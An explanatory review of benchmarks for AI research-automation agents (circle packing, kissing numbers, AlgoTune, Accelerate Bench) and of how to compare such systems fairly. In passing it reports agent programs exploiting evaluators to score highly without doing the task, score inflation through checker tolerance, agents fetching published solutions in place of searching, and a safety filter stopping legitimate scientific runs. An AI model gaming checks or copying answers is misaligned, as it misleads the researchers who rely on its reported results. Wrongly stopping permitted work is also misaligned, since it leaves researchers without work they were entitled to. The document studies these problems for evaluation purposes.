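# Benchmarks for AI research-automation agents in mathematics, algorithm speed, symbolic regression and machine learning: what they measure and how to compare systems fairly

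## How research-automation agents search, and what a benchmark score records

A research-automation agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly proposes solutions to a research task and a separate program, the evaluator, scores each one. The scores help determine which earlier attempts the model is given to build on. The solution is nearly always a computer program, even when the researcher wants a geometric arrangement or a formula, because a model can read and revise a program and a machine can run it. A benchmark for such agents is a set of tasks, each with its evaluator. Developers use benchmarks mostly to argue that one agent searches better than another.

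The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that established the approach. That work was limited to such problems, and the restriction has remained. Four kinds of task now recur in the literature. In mathematical construction, the agent looks for an object, such as a packing of circles, that beats the best-known one on a numerical measure. In algorithm speed-up, it rewrites a working routine to run faster while still giving correct output. In symbolic regression, it looks for a formula that explains a set of data. In machine-learning research, it changes the code that trains a model and is scored on the trained model's performance on data outside the training set.

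### One cycle of the search

One task that appears in many of the papers is to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The user supplies a description of the task in ordinary language, a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program can be crude. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on FunSearch's successor, allows one that only returns constants, provided that it runs. The model may change only the parts of the code that the user marks. For the circles, an evaluator would run the program, confirm that no circle overlaps another or crosses the edge of the square, and add up the radii. No supplier can provide the evaluator in advance. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* describes a commercial service that includes the models, the archive and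 the prompt builder, but leaves the evaluator to the customer.

In each cycle, the harness, which is the code around the model, picks one program from the archive as the "parent" and usually a few others as inspiration. It builds a prompt from the task description, the chosen programs and their scores, and instructions on how to answer. The model returns a proposal, which is either a set of edits to the parent or a complete new program. The evaluator runs the resulting program and returns a score, often with error messages or logs that can go into a later prompt. The harness adds the program and its score to the archive before building the next prompt. This is evolutionary search, which keeps a stock of scored programs and asks the model to modify or combine them. The simplest alternative is independent sampling, which asks the model for fresh solutions from the task description alone and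 keeps the best.

Much of the design effort goes into choosing the parent. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes one rule for this. The harness ranks the programs by score, from best (rank 1) down, and picks the program of rank r as the parent with probability proportional to r^(−α). If α is 0, every program has the same chance. If α is 1 and the archive holds three programs, their chances are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. When α is large, the harness picks the leader almost every time, which brings quick early gains but risks getting stuck on a design that no small edit can improve. FunSearch guards against this with "islands", sub-populations that develop separately. Periodically, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island.

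Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* (2025), the article that announced an open copy of AlphaEvolve, describes such a search on the 26 circles. The starting program set the circles in two rings around a central one and scored about 1.87. By the tenth generation a hexagonal layout had reached 2.18, and by the hundredth a grid had reached 2.32. The last jump, to 2.634, came when a proposed program called a standard numerical optimiser to find the positions instead of laying out the circles by hand. Language models often write programs that do the searching in mathematical tasks. These programs run inside the evaluator, so a count of requests to the model leaves out part of the computing effort.

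A single proposal may take several model calls, each of which is one request to the language model, whatever its length. ShinkaEvolve, for instance, compares new code with the programs in its archive, and if it finds a nearly identical one, it makes a further call to ask whether the new program differs in any way that matters. Calls also vary in how many tokens they use. A token is the unit of text in which suppliers count and price a model's input and output.

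### Runs, budgets and the best-so-far curve

A run is one independent execution of a system on a task, from start to stop. Papers often call it a "seed". The budget is the limit on what the system may spend, whether the experimenter counts in proposals, calls, tokens, money or time. If the proposals in a run receive the scores s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and higher is better, the best-so-far score after t proposals is

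M(t) = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_t).

Plotted against t, or against whatever else the run has spent, this gives the best-so-far curve. Here is an invented run on the circle task, in which the third proposal fails because two circles overlap:

| Proposal t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.80 | 2.05 | 0 | 1.98 | 2.31 | 2.24 | 2.40 |
| M(t) | 1.80 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.40 |

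The curve cannot fall, but it stays flat when proposals fail or score below the best so far, and those proposals still use up budget. The same system on the same task would score 2.05 if this run stopped after four proposals and 2.40 if it stopped after seven. The final score also doesn't show when the agent reached it. A second run that reached 2.40 on its second proposal would tie with this one at t = 7, though it was far ahead at t = 4.

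M(t) is a maximum, so it tends to rise as attempts accumulate, even if the agent samples each attempt independently and carries nothing over from earlier ones. A rising curve therefore does not prove that the agent makes good use of its earlier scores.

Most papers report the best score reached by the end of the search. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim of the search this way, as the highest score in the archive after a fixed number of evaluation steps. But a language model's output varies from one request to the next, so two runs of the same system can end with very different scores. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 4 of 140 runs found FunSearch's best-known result. At that rate, a single repeat run would have about a 3% chance of finding it. Papers therefore need to state whether a score comes from a single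 run, an average, or the best of several runs.

### From FunSearch to agents that direct their own search

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. A cap set is a collection of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three possible values for each coordinate, in which no three points lie on a line. The paper appeared online in December 2023 and in print in *Nature* in 2024. The model wrote only one short function, which ranked the points by priority. A fixed program written by the researchers then added points in that order, skipping any that would form a line with two already chosen. Each prompt showed the model two earlier versions of the function. The experiments used about a million samples from a fast model.

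AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It could change whole files of several hundred lines, compared with 10 to 20 lines for FunSearch, and it needed thousands of samples rather than millions. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best-known construction in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

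Google DeepMind kept AlphaEvolve's code to itself, and other groups soon wrote their own versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve, already lists several of them. Five names come up repeatedly in comparisons:

- OpenEvolve reproduces AlphaEvolve's main parts (prompt builder, group of models, evaluators and archive) as open software.
- ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, tries to get by on fewer proposals by filtering out near-copies and by sending more requests to whichever model has lately produced the best improvements.
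- AdaEvolve, which *AdaEvolve* (2026) introduces, uses the size of recent improvements to set how widely it explores, which sub-population works next and when to ask a model for a new line of attack.
- EvoX has a language model rewrite the rule for choosing and varying programs whenever progress stalls.
- SMCEvolve, the work of Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *SMCEvolve*, treats its current programs as a statistical sample, shifts that sample by stages towards high scores, and stops by a rule of its own.

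In all five, the harness determines what the model sees. Coding agents, which are language models that can write and run code with tools, can make that decision themselves. In *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), the agent looks up past attempts in a database, chooses which to pursue, runs its own experiments in an isolated workspace and decides when to submit a candidate. When the agent stalls, or its accumulated text becomes expensive to re-read, it writes down what it has learned and a new session takes over. CORAL and Meta-Harness also let the agent decide what to look at. The private experiments make such agents harder to compare with the older kind, because an agent may test twenty variants in its workspace and submit one, and the evaluator's log will record only that one.

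### What a published score belongs to

Liu and colleagues compare scores of 2.635 for AlphaEvolve and 2.636 for EvoX on packing 26 circles. The EvoX score comes from their own experiments, which were limited to 100 iterations. They took the AlphaEvolve score from Google DeepMind's publication, which describes a system that ran on Gemini 2.0 models and typically used thousands of samples. EvoX found a slightly better packing, but the two scores are not enough to attribute the improvement to its search strategy. A score depends on the combination of model, harness, prompt, evaluator and budget, and several of these differed between the two systems.

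Each of them can change a score. Novikov and colleagues observe that AlphaEvolve does better as the underlying model improves, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger models. So how much a better model helps depends on the harness, and a comparison of two models in one harness may not hold in another.

Jiang and colleagues ran a fairly clean experiment on the harness. On a task of packing 21 circles, they fixed the number of calls and changed one design choice of SMCEvolve at a time. The full system scored 0.9993, compared with 0.9514 when parents were drawn at random and 0.9760 when the best program was always the parent. These are large effects for a single choice, though each score is the best of only three runs. Four of the nine altered versions scored exactly 0.9379, probably because they all ended on the same packing. If so, much of the ranking depends on whether any of a version's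 three runs happened to find a better one.

The prompt matters at least as much, and it often reflects human work that results tables don't show. OpenEvolve reached its score of 2.634 in two phases. After progress levelled off in the first, the developer enlarged the population, changed the balance of the search and rewrote the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques, one of which the winning program used. *AdaEvolve*, which presents a rival system, says that OpenEvolve fails on this task unless a person stops it after 100 iterations and restarts it with new settings. This claim is consistent with OpenEvolve's own account. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, also describes many months spent finding the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

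An evaluator can score programs incorrectly. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports an audit that reran candidate programs. A headline fivefold advantage disappeared, along with the ranking of strategies it had produced on that task. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier work accepted scoring exploits, which are programs that earn a high score without doing the task, and corrected those evaluators. Scores from before and after such a correction measure different things.

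*Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) plots the best score each strategy can expect against the number of calls available. The gaps between strategies widen and narrow as the number of calls grows, and on some tasks the leading strategy changes. Two correct tables made at different call budgets can therefore have different strategies in first place. The token study found that the number of tokens used per proposal varies with the strategy and the task, so giving each strategy the same number of proposals does not ensure equal token budgets.

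A difference in score is evidence about one of these things only if the others are the same for both systems and there are enough runs to rule out luck. Few comparisons come close to meeting these conditions. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite one with equal budgets, in which Gupta and colleagues tested 30 fixed harnesses. No harness consistently beat a simple baseline when the model or problem changed, and OpenEvolve's complete design ranked last. As the token study notes, even that test included no independent sampling and no audit of the winning programs.

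## Mathematical construction tasks

In a mathematical construction task, the agent looks for an explicit object, and any valid object proves a bound on the best possible value. For example, if 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square have radii that add up to 2.6, then the largest possible sum is at least 2.6, however the circles were found. This is a lower bound. When the aim is to make a quantity small, a valid object gives an upper bound instead. A better object improves the bound, but proving that nothing better exists requires an argument about every possible object.

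Many of the construction tasks in current comparisons come from the work on AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* presents 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve equalled the best-known result on most of them and improved on several, and the paper also lists those on which it fell short. AlphaEvolve usually ran in "search mode", where each proposal is a search program. The program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. A record may come from a chain of such programs, each starting where the last one stopped. The final program may not reproduce the record alone, which is a reason to save the object as well as the code.

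### Packing 26 circles

A solution to the circle task consists of 78 numbers: for each circle i, the coordinates xᵢ and yᵢ of its centre and its radius rᵢ. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, writes out the conditions that a checker has to test:

rᵢ > 0, rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ for every circle,

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair of circles.

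The first line keeps each circle inside the square. The second requires the centres of any two circles to be at least the sum of their radii apart. There are 325 pairs, so a computer can check them almost instantly. If every condition holds, the score is r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆.

A packing that anyone can work out by hand scores within 4% of the best known. Twenty-five circles of radius 0.1 in a 5 × 5 grid fill the square from edge to edge and score 2.5. The gap between four neighbouring circles has room for one more, of radius 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041, which brings the sum to 2.541. The best-known packing scores about 2.636. In *AlphaResearch*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) give 2.634 as the best human result and credit it to D. Cantrell in 2011. The systems now competing on this task score within 0.1% of the best-known packing.

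The radii are easy to find once the centres are fixed. The overlap condition then requires only that rᵢ + rⱼ not exceed the known distance between the two centres, so standard linear programming software can find the largest possible sum. The 52 coordinates of the centres are harder to choose, because there are many arrangements that no small movement improves. A sensible program, such as Sander's starting program, tries many random starts, improves each with a numerical optimiser and then solves for the radii. The score therefore depends heavily on whether the model writes a good optimiser, and also on whether the prompt allows it to. For example, the prompt in *SeaEvo* (2026) supplies geometric hints and the target of 2.635 but discourages iterative search.

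### Points in a triangle, touching spheres and overlapping sets

The Heilbronn problem for triangles asks for n points in a triangle of area 1, placed so that the smallest triangle with three of the points as corners is as large as possible. With 11 points there are 165 such triangles. The checker computes the area of each as

½ |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

and returns the smallest. The record is 0.03652989. Only the smallest triangle counts, and in a good arrangement several tend to tie for smallest. A move that enlarges one of them often shrinks another, so an optimiser that simply follows the slope of the score can get stuck.

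The kissing number in d dimensions is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions and 12 in three. Mathematicians know the exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. The checker represents each outer sphere by a vector of length 1 pointing from the centre towards it. Two spheres do not overlap if the angle between their vectors is at least 60°. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states this condition as an inner product of at most ½ for every pair. If all the vectors have whole-number coordinates and the same squared length q, the limit becomes q/2, and a computer can test it without rounding. A construction with 604 vectors has 182,106 pairs to test.

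The number of spheres rises only in whole steps, so using it as the score gives a search little guidance. Researchers usually fix the number of spheres instead and try to reduce their total overlap to zero.

In Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, the whole numbers 1 to 2n are divided into two sets, A and B, of equal size. The overlap is the largest number of pairs, with a in A and b in B, that share the same difference a − b. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, so its overlap is 2. The split A = {1, 4} and B = {2, 3} produces four different differences, so its overlap is 1. The problem is to find how small the overlap can be, as a fraction of n, when n is very large.

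Agents work on a continuous version, which Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes in terms of step functions. The agent submits a list of values between 0 and 1, which define a function h on the interval from 0 to 2 with total area 1. The score is the largest value, over all shifts x, of

∫ h(t) (1 − h(t + x)) dt,

where t and t + x both stay within the interval. Lower is better. A constant h = ½ scores 0.5, and the best functions score about 0.3809. An agent can also take an existing function, cut its steps more finely and continue from there, so two systems should work under the same limit on the number of steps.

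### Choosing the record to compare with

Published scores mean little without a reference, and the reference can change. The best known lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions has risen several times. It stood at 582 for about 40 years. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* reports that Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 593 in May 2025.

The next advance came from EinsteinArena, a public website where agents submit solutions to open problems, download one another's best submissions and discuss them. On April 8, 2026, an agent there submitted a promising arrangement whose spheres still overlapped slightly. Other agents reduced the overlaps until it became clear that most of the inner products were close to whole numbers. Setting these to exact values produced a valid configuration of 594 spheres. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues then had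 agents extend the method, and the agents reached 604 spheres by April 11 (*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, 2026).

In August 2026 the Station also reached 604, with new exact configurations. Chung and Du (2025) introduced the system in *The Station* as an open environment where several agents do research together. According to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), it typically has six agents, which choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another to read.

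| Spheres in dimension 11 | Found by | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 592 | Ganzhinov | 2022 (preprint) |
| 593 | AlphaEvolve | May 2025 |
| 594, then 604 | Agents on EinsteinArena | April 2026 |
| 604 (new configurations) | The Station | August 2026 |

Suppose a new system now finds 594, which beats the best human result by two and AlphaEvolve by one but falls ten short of the record. The headline comparison should depend on the claim being made. A claim to new mathematics requires comparison with the current record, checked on a stated date. A claim to match AlphaEvolve requires comparison with AlphaEvolve's own figure, ideally reported with its budget. Comparison with the best human result shows how far automated search has gone beyond earlier work by people, but it does not show which of two agents is better.

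Yang and colleagues usefully date the values they compare against. They used an autonomous system called Qiushi Engine to improve the bounds in nineteen other dimensions, and they list the public value that each result beat, as recorded between 24 and 27 September 2026. In dimension 25 the gain was a single sphere, from 197,579 to 197,580. When margins are this small, a reference value even a few weeks out of date could make a tie look like a record.

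The record of 604 is also a poor basis for comparing harnesses, because it is the joint result of agents on EinsteinArena building on one another's submissions. The agents have no common budget, and the site does not require anyone to disclose the people behind an agent.

Other references are weak because few people have tried to beat them. Sander ran a simple loop on twelve sizes of the circle problem, using the records in Packomania, an online catalogue of packings that dates from 1998. For $27.72 in model costs, the run improved ten records for between 101 and 114 circles by 2.4% to 5.4%, and Packomania accepted the improvements. But the starting program had already beaten all ten records before the model changed anything. The model's changes raised the total over the twelve sizes by only about 1%, from 59.39 to 59.98.

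The catalogue's old record for 102 circles was clearly far from the best possible. It listed a sum of radii of 5.055 for 102 circles but 5.164 for 101, and anyone can add a tiny circle in a gap of the 101-circle packing to get a larger sum with 102. On 26 and 32 circles, which many groups have worked on, the same system only matched the record or came within a millionth of it. Before treating a record as a hard target, an experimenter should compare it with the results of the starting program and a standard optimiser.

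A reference result can also be worse than the best one known. Bianchi and colleagues list eleven new records on EinsteinArena, including one on a problem connected with the prime number theorem, where the score rose from AlphaEvolve's 0.92129 to 0.99490. But they also say that people have substantially better solutions to this problem. The agents improved on AlphaEvolve, but "record" seems the wrong word for their result.

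### Tolerance, rounding and ties

Computers store most numbers with small rounding errors, so many checkers accept a slight overlap between circles. This tolerance matters when comparing the top results. If a checker accepts overlaps of up to ε, an agent can add ε/2 to each of the 26 radii and raise their sum by 13ε without finding a better packing. With ε at one millionth, the false gain is 0.000013, about twice the gap between two reported values for the best packing, 2.635977 and 2.635983.

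The safest rule is to allow no overlap at all. Sander's checker applies this rule and recomputes the sum without sharing any code with the program under test. An experimenter can also repair a slightly invalid packing by subtracting the largest violation from every radius. This lowers the score by at most 26 times the violation, and the repaired score is the one to publish.

Kissing configurations don't allow this repair, because the spheres must all keep the same size. Even an overlap of 10⁻¹³ makes a configuration invalid. During the April search, ordinary floating-point arithmetic could no longer determine whether spheres overlapped, and Together AI had to rewrite the checker overnight. EinsteinArena now computes such overlaps to between 30 and 80 significant digits and uses exact arithmetic for whole-number submissions. The site also requires a new leader to beat the old one by a minimum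 margin, which differs by problem. This keeps rounding noise off the leaderboard, though some very small gains still pass. One of the eleven records, for 21 circles in a rectangle, improved the sum from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. Counting broken records gives this improvement the same weight as a gain of eleven spheres.

Rounding or truncating published scores can make equal results look different. Yu and colleagues report 2.636 for their system on 26 circles, against 2.635 for AlphaEvolve, and present this as a win. Bianchi and colleagues give AlphaEvolve's score as 2.635983085. If they are right, truncating that score gives 2.635 and rounding it gives 2.636, so the two systems' scores may not differ. EvoX's apparent lead on this task may have the same explanation. Scores here need to be reported to at least seven or eight decimal places.

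By May 2026 no agent on EinsteinArena had improved on a sum of 2.635983085, which may well be the best possible. If so, an excellent system and an adequate one will both reach it, and their best scores will be tied. They can still be compared by how often their runs reach that sum and how much they spend to get there.

Ties also occur when no system makes progress. Yu and colleagues assembled AlphaResearchComp, a set of eight problems with the best human result for each. Their system, AlphaResearch, beat the human result on two, both of them circle packings. On two others, the starting program already equalled the human result. One concerns polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1, and the other concerns sets of whole numbers with more distinct sums than differences. AlphaResearch, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve all finished both problems with the same score they started with, so a quarter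 of the benchmark could not be used to rank them.

An agent with web access may be able to look up a packing instead of searching for one. *EvoDuet* (2026), which lets an agent look things up as it works, reproduces a query for the coordinates of a packing near 2.635977, meant to let the next program use the published solution directly. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested seven agents on 40 recently solved mathematical problems. No agent solved more than 7 without web access, while the best solved 27 with it, nearly always after fetching the published solution.

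### What construction tasks leave out

A good score on these tasks shows that an agent can write effective numerical search programs when a reliable checker grades every attempt. The mathematician Terence Tao, in remarks published by Google DeepMind (2026), says AlphaEvolve is useful for quickly testing possible inequalities for counterexamples. But people chose the problem, the size n and the scoring rule before the search began. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* adds that AlphaEvolve does best when the score is smooth enough to improve in small steps, and that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of its improvements.

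Construction tasks suit other kinds of mathematics less well. In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tried OpenEvolve on bijections, which are one-to-one pairings between all the members of two sets. They observe that earlier mathematical applications had mostly concerned bounds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom note more broadly that most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which no single object can provide. A construction task also cannot reward discovering that the desired object does not exist.

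AlphaEvolve also has a "generalizer mode", in which one program must work for every size n. It used this mode to find a general construction for the finite-field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set containing a line in every direction. A second AI system, Deep Think, then proved the construction correct, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

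Formal proof search looks directly for a Lean proof instead of a mathematical object. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 353 statements drawn from Paul Erdős's open problems. It resolved 9, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

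This kind of search lacks the steady feedback of a packing score, because Lean either accepts a complete proof or doesn't. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had a cheaper model rank unfinished proofs by how promising they looked. The ranking may matter less than one would expect. A basic agent without it, which only wrote proofs and read Lean's error messages, also solved all nine Erdős problems, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. They tested the basic agent only on those nine, so we don't know how it would have done on the full set.

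A computer can check every step of a proof, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. In two cases, the agent's first proof settled an unintended reading of the word "density", and the researchers had to amend the statement. The headline figure of nine counts formal statements. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, these belong to seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four.

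First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, relies on human judgement instead. Its second round used ten questions that the contributors had solved in their own research but not published, so each had a known answer that no system could look up. The organisers ran four AI systems, and thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten questions received at least one passing answer. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the figure at six or seven, because some answers were borderline for journal acceptance with minor revisions. Referees can judge novelty, clarity and citations, which a checker for circles cannot assess, and they found many citations missing. But referees have to grade each new system's answers afresh, and this is too slow for a research-automation agent that needs feedback on each of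 thousands of proposals.

AI systems can do more in mathematics than construction tasks, and in late 2026 they resolved major open conjectures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which says that a graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size, and disproved a conjecture on sets with distinct subset sums that Erdős had posed in 1931. Both conjectures belong to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems. The main test allowed one attempt and $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved two other problems within that budget, and four other models resolved none. GPT-6 Astra also found the disproof in the main test, but it cost $405 and so did not count towards the model's score. The model proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in extra attempts outside the main test. Yao and colleagues examined 110 research questions that were open at the start of 2026 and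 have since been solved. For 55 of them, the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics.

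## Algorithm speed-up tasks

In an algorithm speed-up task, a program's score depends on its running time, which varies with the machine, the inputs and whatever else the machine is doing. Two laboratories can therefore score the same program differently without either making a mistake. This problem doesn't arise in circle packing, where the sum of the radii is the same on every computer.

### Timing a program

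If the reference program takes time B on a set of inputs and the agent's program takes time T on the same inputs, the speed-up is

s = B / T.

A speed-up of s means that the new program takes 1/s of the original time, so the share of time saved is 1 − 1/s. For example, a speed-up of 2 saves half the time.

The meaning of a speed-up ratio depends on the reference program. Some benchmarks use a standard library function, others use the program given to the agent, and others use a version that a human expert has already optimized. *ParEVO* (2026), which presents a system for writing parallel code, uses two references. On one graph problem, its program ran 4.1 times as fast as an expert's. In a separate test, 30 rounds of search gave a 2.2-fold speed-up over the system's own first program that passed the tests. The second figure measures progress within a search, and the result could still be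 slow by an expert's standards.

A speed-up counts only if the output is correct. For numerical programs, the output usually has to be correct within a tolerance, so a program whose error is close to the limit can pass one check and fail the next. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, checked 173 finished programs twice with the same rules, often on freshly drawn inputs. Ten passed one check and failed the other.

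The inputs must be large enough that the running time far exceeds the clock's error and fixed overheads such as starting the program. A program's first execution is often slower than later ones because the computer is still loading libraries and filling its memory caches. Many experimenters therefore run each program once as a warm-up before recording any times. They then time the reference and new programs repeatedly, alternating between them so that any drift in the machine's speed affects both. Liu and colleagues alternate the programs this way, and on one task they run one warm-up and seven timings of each.

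Both programs also need the same processor cores and memory. One agent in the Accelerate Bench study wrote a parallel version of a fluid simulation that took 1.5 seconds with four threads (parts of a program that run at the same time). With the default setting, which counted all 192 processors of the host machine, it took 11 minutes. Expert code can also lose its advantage on another computer. Chen and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, reran the expert patches from three speed-up benchmarks on different machines and found that many tasks did not consistently meet the benchmarks' own validity rules.

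Timing the reference program against itself is an easy way to estimate the measurement error. When Liu and colleagues did this for their 32 tasks, the measured speed-ups ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, with a median of 0.999. A single measurement of 1.05 is therefore weak evidence of any gain. This test can understate the error for fast programs, because short running times are easier to disturb. On one task, repeated timings of an optimised program typically varied by 34% (the standard deviation divided by the mean), compared with 3.5% for the original.

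### AlgoTune

AlgoTune is a benchmark of 154 numerical-programming tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the benchmark's leaderboard, specialists contributed the tasks, which range from gzip compression and AES encryption to factoring matrices and convex optimisation. The reference programs call popular libraries such as SciPy, scikit-learn and CVXPY. The benchmark's harness, AlgoTuner, lets the model edit, run and profile its code and check the output on held-out tests. It keeps the fastest valid version the model finds within a fixed budget.

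That budget is about one dollar per task. Santilli's personal notes on a published log describe a harness that regularly shows the model its remaining budget and the speed-up it has reached. A dollar pays for many more attempts with a cheap model than with an expensive one, so the leaderboard compares models at equal cost rather than equal numbers of attempts.

Stanford AIMS's *AlgoTune*, a curated record of the results, keeps one final speed-up for each task and model, and also marks it as a pass if it is at least 1.0 and a fail otherwise. A program that runs 50 times as fast therefore gets the same credit as one that gains 0.1%, and timing error alone would let an unchanged program pass about half the time. Because the record has only one value for each task and model, it also can't show how much a model's result varies from run to run.

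### Averaging speed-ups

AlgoTune's headline score is the harmonic mean of the speed-ups over all tasks. This choice affects the ranking, as three invented agents on three tasks show:

| Speed-ups | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Mean share of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 4.00 | 2.15 | 1.43 | 0.30 |
| 1, 1, 100 | 34.00 | 4.64 | 1.49 | 0.33 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

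The arithmetic mean adds the speed-ups and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root. The harmonic mean divides three by the sum of the speed-ups' inverses, so for the first agent it is 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.1) = 1.43.

If each reference program takes one second, the first agent's three programs take 2.1 seconds instead of 3, and 3 / 2.1 is again 1.43. The harmonic mean is the speed-up of the whole set when all the reference programs have the same running time. If the mean share of time saved is r, the harmonic mean is 1 / (1 − r). A benchmark that reports the harmonic mean will therefore rank agents identically to one that reports the mean share of time saved, provided that both treat failures and slowdowns as a speed-up of 1.

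The third agent ranks first by the harmonic mean and last by the arithmetic and geometric means. The arithmetic mean is a poor choice because one very large speed-up can outweigh all the other results. The geometric mean counts every doubling of speed equally, so raising a speed-up from 10 to 100 counts as much as raising it from 1 to 10. This suits someone looking for exceptional programs. The harmonic mean gives very little weight to the gain from 10 to 100, because little time is left to save, so it suits a user who wants to know how much computing time an agent would save across many tasks.

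Converting scores to time saved also makes small differences easier to judge. *SEDIMA* (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) tested five models on AlgoTune in OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, with 100 proposals per run. It tested each combination with and without a memory that stores lessons from earlier runs on other problems. The harmonic means ranged from 1.44 to 1.94.

| Average over five models | Without memory | With memory |
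|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1.69 | 1.77 |

OpenEvolve's average speed-up of 1.64 without the memory corresponds to about 39% less running time. Switching to ShinkaEvolve saves about two percentage points more, and adding the memory to OpenEvolve saves about three. Switching from the weakest of the five models to the strongest saves about 15 percentage points. The memory helped in all ten pairs of runs, so its benefit is probably real. But each score comes from a single run, and the memory makes extra model calls that don't count toward the limit of 100 proposals.

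### Accelerate Bench and whole applications

An AlgoTune task is a self-contained function, whereas Accelerate Bench, which dates from November 2026, consists of 32 complete workflows. Most are built on scientific applications from supercomputing competitions, and the workflows include molecular simulations, weather models and genome assembly. An agent first has to find out which routines take the most time, because even eliminating a routine that takes 20% of the total would make the whole program only 1.25 times as fast.

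Each agent has eight hours per task, on four or eight processor cores. It can edit the source code, the build settings and some of the libraries, and it can run a public test, typically on two inputs, without limit. A private verifier then rebuilds the final version and times it, typically on four inputs, some of them new and often larger. The reward for a correct program is the share of baseline time saved, max(0, 1 − T/B), where T is the program's running time and B is the baseline's. An incorrect program scores 0. The overall score is the mean reward over the 32 tasks, from one run per task.

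Liu and colleagues tested 16 agents, with the GPT models in the Codex harness and the others in Claude Code. Seven of them show the spread:

| Model | Mean share of time saved | Geometric mean speed-up | Tasks at least 2× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94 | 22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 2.42 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 2.40 | 17 |
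| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 2.47 | 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 1.92 | 8 |
| Hy3 | 25.5% | 1.76 | 9 |

Of the 512 programs, 472 passed, so correctness did not separate the agents. GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 tasks but scored below Kimi K3, which was correct on 28. The ranking here also depends on the choice of average. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads on time saved and Claude Opus 5.5 leads on the geometric mean, while Kimi K3 ranks below both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on one average and above both on the other.

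Most of the gap between the two Claude models comes from three Opus 5.5 runs that scored 0 because the provider's safety system flagged them as cybersecurity or biology work and stopped them. Replacing those three scores with Sonnet 5.5's results on the same tasks gives Opus 5.5 a score of 65.2%.

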